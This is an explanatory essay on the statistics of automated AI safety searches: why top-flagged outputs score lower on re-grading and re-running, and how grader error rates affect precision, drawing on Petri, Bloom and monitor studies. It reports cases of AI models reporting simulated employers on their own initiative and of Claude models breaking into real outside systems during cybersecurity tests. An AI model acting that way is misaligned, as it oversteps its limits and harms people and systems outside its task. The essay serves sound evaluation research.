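# Re-running the most dangerous-looking AI outputs from a search: the winner's curse and how to confirm a finding

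## Searches, graders and flagged outputs

Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and software now does much of the work. It sends a model thousands of prompts, a second AI system scores the outputs, and people read only those with the worst scores. This kind of search suits the problem because the behaviour that matters most may turn up once in hundreds of conversations, and no team could read them all. But an output can reach the top of the list because it is dangerous, because the model happened to produce something unusual that time, or because the scoring system misjudged it. Anyone who repeats the test should therefore expect a milder result on average, and some findings will vanish. This matters a good deal if a company or government is about to act on them.

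### How a search runs

In a search, the evaluator writes prompts or has another model write them, then draws one or more outputs from the model being tested for each prompt. A prompt is everything that model receives before it answers, including the user's message, any standing instructions from the operator, and the conversation so far. An output may be a single reply or the whole transcript of a long task.

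A grader then scores each output for danger, say from 1 to 10. The grader is usually a language model with written scoring instructions, but sometimes a classifier trained for the purpose. An output that scores above the evaluator's threshold is a flagged output, and a prompt that produced at least one flagged output is a flagged prompt. The flagged outputs, sorted from most to least dangerous by score, make up the shortlist that people read.

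Petri is an open-source tool of this kind published by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The researcher supplies seed instructions, each a plain-language description of a scenario to try. An auditor model turns each one into a conversation with the model under test, playing the user and making up the results of any tool calls. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model (the grader) scores every transcript on several dimensions, such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests, and people then read the most concerning ones. The pilot tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has also used it.

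A full audit is larger than the pilot. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, each model goes through 2,300 sessions drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with scores on roughly 30 dimensions. Two sessions per scenario can reveal a behaviour but are far too few to estimate how often the scenario produces it. If the judge rates every session on every dimension, the audit produces about 69,000 scores, and each one increases the chance that some high-ranking result is a fluke. Anthropic reasonably advises that individual findings from Petri "warrant further investigation".

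### Why outputs and grades vary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. An early difference can change the rest of the answer, since an answer that opens with an apology tends to continue quite differently from one that opens with "Sure". Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, though tiny numerical differences between runs can still change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. In an audit like Petri's, the auditor's messages also vary, so two sessions with the same seed instruction may differ from the first line.

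Most graders are also language models, so their scores vary randomly too. An output that scores 8 on one pass may score 6 on the next. Switching to a different grader can change the scores even more. When Anthropic built Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, its researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 different models grade them. They compared the results by rank correlation, which is 1 when two graders put the transcripts in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 0.86 against the human labels and the worst reached 0.23. Forty transcripts is a small sample, but the spread is too wide for sample size to explain. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels especially well at the extremes of the scale, which is reassuring for anyone who uses it with a threshold, but not for anyone who uses one of the other ten graders.

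Some outputs get no grade because the grader declines to rate them. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), two graders read the same 893 audit transcripts to rate the auditor's conduct rather than the target's. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them (14%), mostly ones about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. The researchers averaged the two ratings where they had both, used one where they had one, and dropped any transcript with neither. This is a sensible approach, but the missing ratings were mainly on subjects where a safety evaluator would most want them.

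So the score that puts an output on the shortlist has three ingredients:

score = what the prompt typically yields + luck of the draw + grader error

The evaluator sees only the total of the three components. Keeping the highest totals favours outputs for which all three were high, but only what the prompt typically yields reliably recurs in a re-run.

### Three claims that one transcript can seem to support

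Suppose the shortlist contains a transcript in which a model gives usable help with a serious crime. Someone might say that the text is dangerous, that the prompt produces dangerous text, or that the model has crossed a red line. These claims need different evidence, though people switch between them in conversation.

How the text was produced doesn't affect whether it is dangerous. The transcript is fixed, and a competent reader can check whether the instructions would work and whether they add anything to what a library would supply.

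A claim about the prompt is a claim about its true rate, which is the probability that the prompt, under fixed settings, yields a truly dangerous output. If the grader was right, one transcript shows that the rate is above zero and little else. The settings must be fixed because a rate measured in one version of a scenario may be badly wrong for a similar version. After Petri found models that tried to report their simulated employers for wrongdoing, Anthropic's researchers varied the scenario one feature at a time. Some models attempted a report even when the supposed wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy. GPT-5's average score for this behaviour was about 0.25 in the original scenario and under 0.05 when the researchers removed the instruction that gave the model freedom to act on its own.

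Bloom instead measures a rate for a whole family of scenarios. It takes a single behaviour, generates 100 distinct rollouts (simulated conversations or tasks), and reports the share that score at least 7 out of 10, with three repetitions to show how much that share varies. A family could show 5% because every scenario in it occasionally produces the behaviour or because a few nearly always do. An evaluator must sample single prompts many times to find out which.

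The claim about the model is the largest of the three. A red line is a behaviour or capability that an agreement, law or policy prohibits in an AI system, so the claim depends on the wording of a rule as well as on measurements. Even a score in the prohibited range may not establish that a model has crossed the line. Anthropic tested a variant of Claude Mythos 5.1, built to help with any request, on running an influence campaign. The variant scored within the range the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to separate strong models any longer) and because its targets were simulated people.

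Anthropic judged that the earlier Mythos 5 had the capabilities it calls CB-1, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, but had not reached CB-2, which relates to novel ones. It said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models. In both cases the company applied its own thresholds to its own product. Rival companies or states agreeing on a rule would have to decide in advance who makes such a judgement and on what evidence.

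### Re-grading and re-running

Reports often use "reproducing" a flagged output to describe two different checks. Re-grading means scoring the same stored output again. Re-running means generating a new output from the same prompt and settings, and scoring that.

Re-grading helps show whether the text is dangerous. If a careful human reader finds the transcript harmless, the flag was a grader error and that transcript needs no further checking, though the prompt might still produce worse outputs. Re-grading with the same grader averages out its randomness, but a grader that mistakes fiction for a confession will probably make the same mistake every time.

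Re-running the prompt helps estimate how often the model writes dangerous text. Suppose readers agree that the transcript is dangerous, and then twenty new outputs from the same prompt are all harmless. Those outputs lower the estimated rate, but the first output was still dangerous. "The finding did not reproduce" could describe this case or one in which the grader wrongly flagged a harmless output, and the two call for different responses.

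With long conversations, the evaluator also has to decide what "the same prompt" means. The evaluator can replay the stored conversation up to the last turn and draw only the model's final reply, which measures how often the model misbehaves once the conversation has reached that point. Or the evaluator can go back to the seed instruction and let the auditor start again, which measures how often a conversation gets to that point and then goes wrong. A fresh start will often give the lower figure, because many conversations never get that far. Neither method is the correct one in general, but comparing a figure from a replay with one from a fresh start means very little.

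### Where the statistical ideas come from

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme noisy measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. The English scientist Francis Galton named it and published the first good measurements of it in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886). He had noticed that large seeds produced offspring smaller than themselves and small seeds produced larger ones. To get evidence from people, he offered prizes for family records and collected the heights of 930 adult children and their 205 pairs of parents. He scaled the women's heights up by 8%, averaged each pair of parents, and measured how far each height was from the population average of 68¼ inches. Children typically deviated from that average by two-thirds as much as their parents did. For example, parents three inches above average had children about two inches above it.

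Galton then read the same table in the other direction, from children to parents. A man three inches above average most probably had parents only one inch above average. Very tall couples are much rarer than middling ones, so an exceptionally tall man more often has middling parents and is tall by chance. An evaluator with an alarming output is likewise trying to infer the source from the result. If ordinary prompts far outnumber dangerous ones, an odd result from an ordinary prompt is a plausible explanation, however striking the output.

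Regression to the mean appears wherever two measurements agree only in part, as two scores from the same prompt do. Galton attributed it to ancestry, which he thought diluted the parents' peculiarities, but it doesn't depend on heredity.

The winner's curse comes from the oil business. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, published "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations", which tried to explain why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had earned so little. AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, traces the phrase "winner's curse" to that article. The economist Richard Thaler (1988) explains the reasoning using a tract of land that is worth the same to every bidder. Each company asks its experts for an estimate, and the estimates are right on average but vary. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid most, so the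 winner is likely to be a company whose experts guessed too high, even if nobody is biased or foolish. "On Competitive Bidding", a 1975 paper, built a formal model of the engineers' hypothesis and found that it held much more generally than they had proposed.

A search for dangerous outputs has no rival bidders, as an auction does, but Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the curse does not require them. A single decision maker who ranks options by their estimated value and takes the top one should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces a small example of theirs. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the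 decision maker picks an option with such an estimate. If the two errors always go in the same direction, the chosen estimate is no longer too high on average, because choosing between the options no longer selects for error.

In a search, the options are outputs or prompts, and the estimates are the grader's scores. The winner's curse means that a candidate chosen for its high score tends to have a lower true value than the score suggests. The size of the gap depends on how many candidates there were and how noisy the scores are, and a search has thousands of candidates rather than the two in the example.

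### A worked search

In a hypothetical search that illustrates these effects, an evaluator draws 100 outputs from each of 1,000 prompts, or 100,000 in all. Twenty of the prompts have a true rate of 5% and the other 980 have a true rate of zero, but the evaluator doesn't know this.

| | 20 dangerous prompts | 980 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs drawn | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| True rate | 5% | 0% |
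| Chance that the grader flags a dangerous output | 100% | no such outputs |
| Chance that the grader flags a harmless output | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The grader catches every dangerous output, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags, is one in a thousand. To keep the arithmetic simple, it answers yes or no instead of giving a score out of ten, each draw is independent, and the grader's mistakes fall at random on harmless outputs from either group of prompts. In practice, graders' mistakes tend to cluster on particular kinds of text, and few prompts have a true rate of exactly zero. The evaluator sees only which outputs the grader flagged and which prompts they came from.

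## Why the most dangerous-looking outputs score lower the second time

The grader in the worked search answers only yes or no. Most graders give a score, which lets an evaluator calculate in advance how far the top output's score should fall when someone checks it. The calculation needs the number of outputs in the search and how much the prompts, the outputs and the grader's readings each vary.

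### Splitting the score

Suppose a search draws one output from each of N prompts, and a grader scores each output from 0 to 100. Each score is then a sum:

score = m + A + B + C

Here m is the average score in the whole search. A (the prompt effect), B (the luck of the draw) and C (grader noise) are the three ingredients described earlier, now measured as distances above or below average, so each averages zero across the search. C covers only the part of the grader's error that changes from one reading of a text to the next. The variances of A, B and C are a, b and c. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If A, B and C vary independently, the variance of the scores is a + b + c.

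The evaluator wants to know how much of a high score belongs to the prompt. Neyman (2023), in *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?*, answers the same question for trials of medical treatments by calculating one average in two ways. Let S = A + B + C be the amount by which a score exceeds m. Multiplying A by S gives A² + AB + AC. The last two terms average zero, so the product averages a. Now suppose that the best guess of A is always some fixed fraction k of S. Then the product also averages k times the average of S², which is k(a + b + c). Setting the two results equal gives

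k = a / (a + b + c)

For normal distributions (bell curves), the best guess is a fixed fraction, so the formula is exact. By the same argument, A + B, the part that stays with the stored text, makes up (a + b) / (a + b + c) of the excess on average.

Scores move toward the average by the same fraction whether or not anyone selected the output. In Neyman's example, the treatments' true quality has a standard deviation of 1. If the trial noise also has a standard deviation of 1, a result of 4 implies a true quality of about 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, even a result of 10 implies a true quality of only 1. The trials are unbiased in both cases. Selection matters because it picks out the largest scores, which are furthest above the average and so lose the most points. The mildest outputs would likewise score higher the second time, though evaluators seldom check.

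### How high the top score climbs

The highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, some number of standard deviations above the mean. That number, κ_N, has no simple exact formula, but computers can calculate it. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a reference page by the writer Gwern, gives 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. For larger searches, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a formula that works up to 100 million draws:

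κ_N ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

This comes to 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 4.39 for 100,000. It grows slowly because the bell curve thins out so fast, and even ten billion draws reach only about 6.45. A simpler expression people often quote, √(2 ln N), is an upper bound, and for 1,000 draws it gives 3.72, about 15% too high.

### The drop in numbers

If a = 25, b = 50 and c = 50, the scores have a variance of 125 and a standard deviation of about 11.2 points. With 1,000 outputs, the top one should score about 3.24 × 11.2 = 36 points above the mean.

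Re-grading keeps A and B but draws a new C, so on average it preserves 75/125, or 60%, of the excess, which is about 22 points. Re-running keeps only A, so on average it preserves 25/125, or 20%, which is about 7 points. If the average output in the search scores 20 and the threshold for a flag is 50, the top output scores 56 at first but averages about 42 when re-graded and about 27 when re-run. Both averages are below the threshold, even though nothing went wrong with the search and the grader has no bias.

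| Average points above the mean | 100 outputs | 1,000 outputs | 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score in the search | 28 | 36 | 49 |
| Same output, re-graded | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| Same prompt, re-run | 6 | 7 | 10 |

A larger search finds somewhat more dangerous prompts, but most of what it adds to the top score is luck. Going from 1,000 outputs to 100,000 raises the top score by about 13 points, and fewer than 3 of those come from the prompt. The top-scoring output also usually doesn't come from the most dangerous prompt. Prompt effects here have a standard deviation of 5, so the most dangerous of 1,000 prompts is typically about 16 points above the mean, while the prompt behind the top score averages 7 points above it. An evaluator who re-runs only the top find will probably miss the most dangerous prompt.

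These figures are averages, and single re-runs scatter widely around them. In the search of 1,000, the score from re-running the top prompt has a standard deviation of about 11 points. About one re-run in four would score below the average of the whole search, and only about one in 250 would match the original score. So one low score on a re-run is weak evidence that the prompt is harmless.

Animal breeders use the same arithmetic to predict how much of a prize animal's advantage its offspring will inherit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies it to AI systems that choose among their own revisions.

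### What each drop tells the evaluator

The drop from 36 points to 22 on re-grading comes entirely from grader noise. The model produced no new outputs, so the drop is not evidence about the model. An evaluator who sees a large drop should grade each output several times and average the scores before ranking the outputs.

The further fall from 22 to 7 comes from luck in which output the prompt happened to produce. The stored text is still as dangerous as the re-grade suggests, but the prompt doesn't usually produce anything like it. That is probably reassuring if the harm is a rude reply, but a single output may be enough to matter if it gives working instructions for a weapon.

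The evaluator can also estimate the variances from the two drops. If a whole shortlist keeps 60% of its excess when re-graded and 20% when re-run, then prompts account for 20% of the variance, output luck for 40% and grader noise for 40%. The original scores alone are not enough to estimate this split, because any a, b and c that add up to 125 produce the same spread of scores and the same expected top score. The estimate wrongly counts a grader's mistake as real danger if the grader repeats it on the same text or on everything a prompt yields.

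A developer can easily mistake this drop for an improvement in the model. Suppose the developer changes the model after the search, re-runs the flagged prompts and finds that the worst one's score has fallen by 29 points. In this example, it would have fallen by 29 points on average even without the change. To learn whether the change helped, the developer has to re-run the same prompts on the old model too and compare the two sets of new outputs.

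### When the grader answers yes or no

A perfect grader that answers only yes or no has no noise, so grading the same output again gives the same answer. Running the prompts again will still give lower scores on average, by an amount that depends on how much the prompts differ from one another.

Two hypothetical pools of prompts each have an average true rate of 1%. The rates in each pool follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, give it an average of α/(α + β).

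| | Wide pool: Beta(0.05, 4.95) | Narrow pool: Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Average true rate | 1% | 1% |
| Prompts with a rate below 0.1% | 78% | 9% |
| Prompts with a rate above 10% | 3% | 0.003% |
| Chance that a prompt which hit once hits again | 17.5% | 2% |

If an evaluator draws one output from each of 1,000 prompts, either pool will yield about ten dangerous outputs, and the results won't show which pool they came from. Re-running the ten flagged prompts 20 times each would distinguish the pools, because the wide pool would yield about 35 dangerous outputs and the narrow one about 4.

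The chance of a repeat after one hit in one draw is (α + 1)/(α + β + 1), which is 1.05/6 for the wide pool and 2/101 for the narrow one. Both exceed the 1% average because a prompt's chance of being flagged is proportional to its true rate, so high-rate prompts are overrepresented among those flagged. For a pool of any shape, the chance of a repeat equals the average rate plus the ratio of the rates' variance to their average. If every prompt had a rate of exactly 1%, a flagged prompt would repeat 1% of the time, the same as any other prompt.

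The initial hit was truly dangerous in all of these cases. Even so, a flagged prompt from the wide pool has a 48% chance of giving five harmless re-runs in a row, and one from the narrow pool has a 91% chance. Five harmless re-runs are therefore common even when a pool contains some very dangerous prompts.

The expected rate also depends on how many draws the search needed to get its hit. After h hits in n draws, the expected rate is (α + h)/(α + β + n). A prompt that hit once in 100 draws has an expected rate of 1% in both pools, because the 99 harmless outputs cancel the advantage of coming from the wide pool. An evaluator who saves the dangerous output but not the number of harmless ones can't make this correction.

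### Heavy tails

The wide pool's flagged prompts repeat more often because its danger is concentrated in a few extreme prompts. Something similar holds for scores. Under a bell curve, extreme values are very rare, but some quantities have heavy tails, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. How the top find scores the second time depends on whether the danger or the noise has the heavy tail.

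Suppose ordinary scores in a search have a standard deviation of 10, and one prompt in 500 reliably yields outputs that score about 60 points higher. An output that scores 60 above average almost certainly came from such a prompt, since the odds against an ordinary prompt scoring that high by luck are more than 100,000 to one. A re-run should score about 60 above average again. If instead no such prompts exist, but the grader mistakenly adds 60 points to one output in 500 at random, the scores have the same distribution. The top score is then almost certainly a grading error, and a re-run should score about average.

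Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, explain why the shape of the distribution matters. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) Under a bell curve, each further step from the mean is much less likely than the last. A value at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of also being above 5. A very high total is therefore most likely to combine a fairly high true value with a fairly large error. With heavy tails, one huge component is more likely than two moderately large ones, so a very high total is almost all true value or almost all error.

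Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens to the selected items as the selection threshold rises without limit. They studied reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, much as a grader does. Let V be the true value, X an independent error and t the threshold that V + X must reach. If X is heavy-tailed and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average V of the selected items returns to the average for all items as t rises, so the search ends up selecting only for error. If X's tail is lighter than any exponential, as a bell curve's is, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected items grows without bound. Swapping V and X in the heavy-tailed theorem gives the result an evaluator hopes for. If danger has the much heavier tail, the average error among the top finds shrinks to zero and those finds are almost entirely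 real.

True danger often has an upper limit, since a true rate can't exceed 100%. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers this case for a procedure that draws many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's true value approaches the top of its range if the errors are normally distributed. If the error's tail falls off exponentially, the winner's true value levels off between the average and the top, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the average.

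The winner's true value may not start to fall until the search includes a very large number of candidates. In their simulations of up to 512 candidates, it rose and then fell when the errors had very heavy tails, but it did not fall when the tails were only slightly heavy. A pilot of a hundred outputs has the same limitation, because it gives almost no information about errors that occur once in ten thousand outputs.

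The evidence on real scoring models is mildly encouraging. Kwa and colleagues had one reward model score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. Neither study tested graders of dangerous behaviour, so an evaluator can't assume that those graders' scores also have light tails. An evaluator can't settle this by studying the scores alone, either. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where selection would go wrong from the spread of the top scores and did worse than chance, while measures that used the correct answers did very well.

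### Where the model breaks down

Kwa and colleagues' theorems on selection above a threshold assume that errors are independent of true value, though they say this seems to be false in practice. A mild correlation makes little difference if both are normally distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the share of a very high score that is real when the two are correlated. In the example above, the stored text accounts for a variance of 75 and the grader for 50, and the real share is 60%. A covariance of 20 between them would lower it to 58%, and a covariance of −20 would raise it to 65%.

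Errors are a more serious problem when they are uneven across items. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normally distributed and the scorer is noisy on ordinary items but makes no errors on extreme ones. The highest scores then nearly all come from ordinary items, because only they can get a large boost from error. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected items therefore stays within the ordinary range. If the scorer were equally noisy on every item, that average would keep growing, even though the scorer would be less accurate on extreme items.

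El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish selection that becomes useless from selection that becomes harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harmful case in which the largest errors fall on the items of lowest true value, so selecting for high scores drives the true value to its minimum. An evaluator's shortlist would then contain the most innocuous texts in the search. Gui and colleagues show that normally distributed errors can have the same effect if they are largest on low-value items.

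This unevenness does occur. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used several reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If scores are normally distributed, the highest score comes from the more variable group once the search is large enough. Suppose dangerous outputs averaged 30 points more than harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 10 for dangerous outputs and 20 for harmless ones. By the paper's formula, the highest score would then come from a harmless output once the search exceeded about 90 outputs. The formula ignores how common each group is, and harmless outputs are usually more common, which gives them a further advantage.

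The variance calculation also assumes that every prompt is equally noisy. Role-play scenarios probably produce more varied outputs than factual questions, so they would fill the top of the list even if they were no more dangerous on average. Neyman considers a set of trials in which half have a noise of 1 and half have a noise of 3, and nobody knows which are which. A result of 2 implies a true quality of about 0.60, but a result of 4 implies only 0.53, because it probably came from a noisier trial. If the noise level varies with no upper limit, the implied true quality is highest for a result of about 2.8 and falls for results above that.

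The formulas also assume that a search draws one independent output per prompt and scores it on an unbounded scale, which real searches don't do. Anthropic's audits run two sessions per scenario, and both share a prompt effect, so the audits offer somewhat fewer independent chances of an extreme score than there are sessions. Petri's auditor can go back and try another approach, so its later attempts are not random draws. Most outputs in a typical search are plainly harmless and score at the bottom of the scale, so the scores don't follow a bell curve. Several outputs may also tie at the maximum, where re-grading can only lower their scores or leave them unchanged. The formulas are good for predicting that scores will drop and for separating the causes, but an evaluator should measure the size of the drop by re-grading and re-running a sample of the flagged outputs.

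## Why grader errors come to dominate a large search

Some of a grader's mistakes survive re-grading, and a large search can collect many of them. In the simplest kind of search, a bigger search makes the list of flagged prompts worse because the grader has more chances to be wrong. It doesn't make the list of flagged outputs worse, though people often assume it does.

### Precision per output

In the worked search, the grader flags about 200 of the 100,000 outputs. The 20 dangerous prompts yield 2,000 outputs, of which 5%, or 100, are dangerous. The grader catches all of these. It also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the 99,900 harmless outputs, which adds about 100 more. Precision per output is therefore about 100/200, or 50%.

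Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let π be the base rate (the share of all outputs in the search that are truly dangerous), s the grader's sensitivity (the share of dangerous outputs that it flags) and f its false positive rate. Then

precision per output = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are dangerous and flagged, and the denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless and flagged. With π = 0.001, s = 1 and f = 0.001, the formula again gives 50%.

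If one output in a thousand is dangerous, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand will be wrong in about half of its flags. If this false positive rate, f, were 1% instead of 0.1%, precision per output would be 9%, and if f were 0.01%, it would be 91%. Sensitivity affects precision less. With f at 0.1%, a grader that missed half of the dangerous outputs would still have a precision of 33%.

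The formula doesn't include the size of the search, so precision per output stays at 50% as long as the evaluator samples at random and doesn't change the threshold. A million outputs from the same prompts would give about 1,000 true flags and 1,000 false ones.

### Precision per prompt

Evaluators often report flagged prompts instead, and a prompt counts as flagged if any of its outputs is flagged. A harmless prompt goes unflagged only if the grader judges all n of its outputs correctly, which has probability 0.999ⁿ. Each output from a dangerous prompt has a 5.095% chance of being flagged (5% from dangerous outputs, plus 0.1% of the remaining 95%), so the prompt goes unflagged with probability 0.94905ⁿ.

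With 100 draws per prompt, 9.5% of the harmless prompts and 99.5% of the dangerous ones get at least one flag. That means 93 harmless prompts and 20 dangerous ones are flagged, so precision per prompt is 20/113, or 18%.

| Draws per prompt | Flagged outputs | Precision per output | Dangerous prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 | about 50% |
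| 10 | 20 | 50% | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 20 | 93 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 20 | 620 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 20 | 980 | 2% |

Drawing 100 outputs per prompt will usually find all 20 dangerous prompts. Once all 20 are found, more draws can add only harmless prompts to the list. By 10,000 draws per prompt, the grader has flagged every prompt, so precision per prompt has fallen to 2%, the share of prompts that were dangerous to begin with.

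The two precisions differ because the flags are spread unevenly. After 100 draws, the 20 dangerous prompts have about 102 flags, or five each. The 93 harmless prompts have 98, mostly one each. A team that reads one flagged output per prompt to avoid repetition will therefore find that about one in six is dangerous, even though half of all the flagged outputs are.

Counting the flags on each prompt recovers much of the precision lost by listing every prompt with at least one flag. After 100 draws, about 19 dangerous prompts and only 4 or 5 harmless ones have two or more flags, so requiring two flags raises precision per prompt from 18% to about 81%. After 1,000 draws, about 260 harmless prompts have two or more flags, so that rule is much less useful. But requiring ten flags would keep all 20 dangerous prompts and almost certainly no harmless ones. Extra draws therefore help an evaluator who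 compares flag rates, but hurt one who only checks whether a prompt was ever flagged. This assumes that the grader's mistakes are random. A harmless prompt could easily collect fifty flags if it tends to produce text that the grader always misreads.

### A case where the right answer was checkable

These effects are easy to see in computer code because a program can check whether the code is valid. In Fetanat (2026), *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, three versions of a small language model answered 421 coding problems, and a larger model graded each answer without running it. Approving an answer here corresponds to flagging an output in a search. Two of the versions were damaged, for unknown reasons, and 67% of one version's answers were not valid Python.

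The grader approved 83% of that version's valid answers and 61% of its invalid ones. By Bayes' rule, 59% of the answers it approved were invalid code. Only 0.4% of the undamaged version's answers were invalid, so the same weakness barely affected its approvals. The change in the mix of answers is enough to produce this difference, even if the grader was equally accurate on both versions.

Allowing more attempts then made the damage hard to detect. With one attempt, the grader's approval rate was 16 percentage points lower for the damaged version than for the undamaged one. With 128 attempts, when one approval was enough to count a problem as solved, the gap shrank to 0.7 points and the damaged version scored 96%. Excluding approvals of invalid code lowered that score to 67%.

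Fetanat also ran the code against tests, and the damaged version passed at least once on only 28% of problems. That figure is probably too low, because many of the questions left out the function name used in the tests. Supplying the names in a separate run raised the undamaged version's score on those questions from 12% to 79%. The fall from 96% to 67% on the syntax check is safer evidence, because that check doesn't depend on function names. The study also doesn't show that a model had learned to fool its grader, because a version trained on real test results broke in much the same way as one trained on a grader's approval.

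### Searching more widely

An evaluator can also enlarge a search by adding prompts. If the new prompts resemble the old ones, neither precision changes. For example, 10,000 prompts with one draw each would give about ten true flags and ten false ones. But evaluators usually start with the prompts they expect to cause trouble, so the prompts they add later tend to have a lower base rate, which reduces both precisions.

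Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an extreme case. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. The company found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and a fourth among transcripts that scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

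The wider search had two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude, the more expensive grader, then reviewed those. If the first stage lost no real cases, it raised the base rate about fiftyfold. Even so, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 in the second stage would have produced about 92 false alarms, compared with four real incidents. At this scale, almost any grader will produce mostly false flags, and someone has to read them. The search was still worth running because Anthropic wanted to know whether there was a fifth incident and did not need high precision. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check that the method could detect such cases, though four is a small number.

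### A published false positive rate

Few developers publish the error rates of the graders they use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives some for a monitor that Anthropic runs on conversations with Claude. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, and to score the conversation's priority for human review. With Claude Fable 5, the monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

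*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test of how models respond to attempts to get past their safeguards, reports very different figures. Its combined graders miss 16.4% of hazardous responses and wrongly flag 37.9% of safe ones. Applying Bayes' rule to both sets of figures shows how much the chance that a flagged response is hazardous depends on the base rate.

| Share of items truly harmful | Precision with 78% sensitivity, 1% false positives | Precision with 83.6% sensitivity, 37.9% false positives |
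|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 20% |
| 1% | 44% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.02% |

The benchmark's graders were deliberately tuned to miss little, which produces more false flags. They also graded responses to adversarial prompts, which can be encoded, written as stories or otherwise odd, and which trained people find hard to judge too. The table therefore doesn't show that one grader is nearly forty times better than the other. A false positive rate describes a grader on a particular kind of text, so a rate measured on everyday conversations will greatly underestimate the number of false flags in a search full of strange ones.

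The 78% was also measured against another classifier, so it reflects agreement between two AI systems. If both mistake a harmless conversation for misuse, the flag counts as a successful catch. If the monitor flags real misuse that the stronger classifier missed, the flag counts as an error, assuming the false positive rate was measured the same way. This second problem is a practical one, since Zhang and colleagues report that the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The first column of precisions is therefore best read as the share of flags that the stronger classifier would also label as misuse. A careful person might agree with a larger or smaller share.

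### Keeping only the highest scores

Precision per output stays constant only while the score threshold stays fixed. Many teams instead read a fixed number of outputs, say the top 20, however many the search produced. The score needed to reach the top 20 rises as the search grows, so these teams read outputs from further out in the tail of the score distribution.

Whether this helps depends on which outputs fill the tail. Among outputs with a given score,

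odds of being dangerous = π/(1 − π) × (share of dangerous outputs with that score) / (share of harmless outputs with that score)

Suppose the grader in the worked search scores outputs from 1 to 10 and flags anything that scores 7 or higher. Suppose also that 10 of the 100 dangerous outputs get the top score, as do 30 of the 100 harmless outputs it wrongly flags. This could easily happen if real help with a crime tends to be dry and incomplete, while a lurid short story matches every line of the scoring instructions.

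A search of 10,000 outputs would then give about 20 flags, so a team that read the top 20 would read every flag and find half of them dangerous. A search of 100,000 would give 200 flags, 40 of them with a score of 10. The top 20 would all come from those 40, and only a quarter would be dangerous, even though the grader is the same and half of all the flags are still dangerous.

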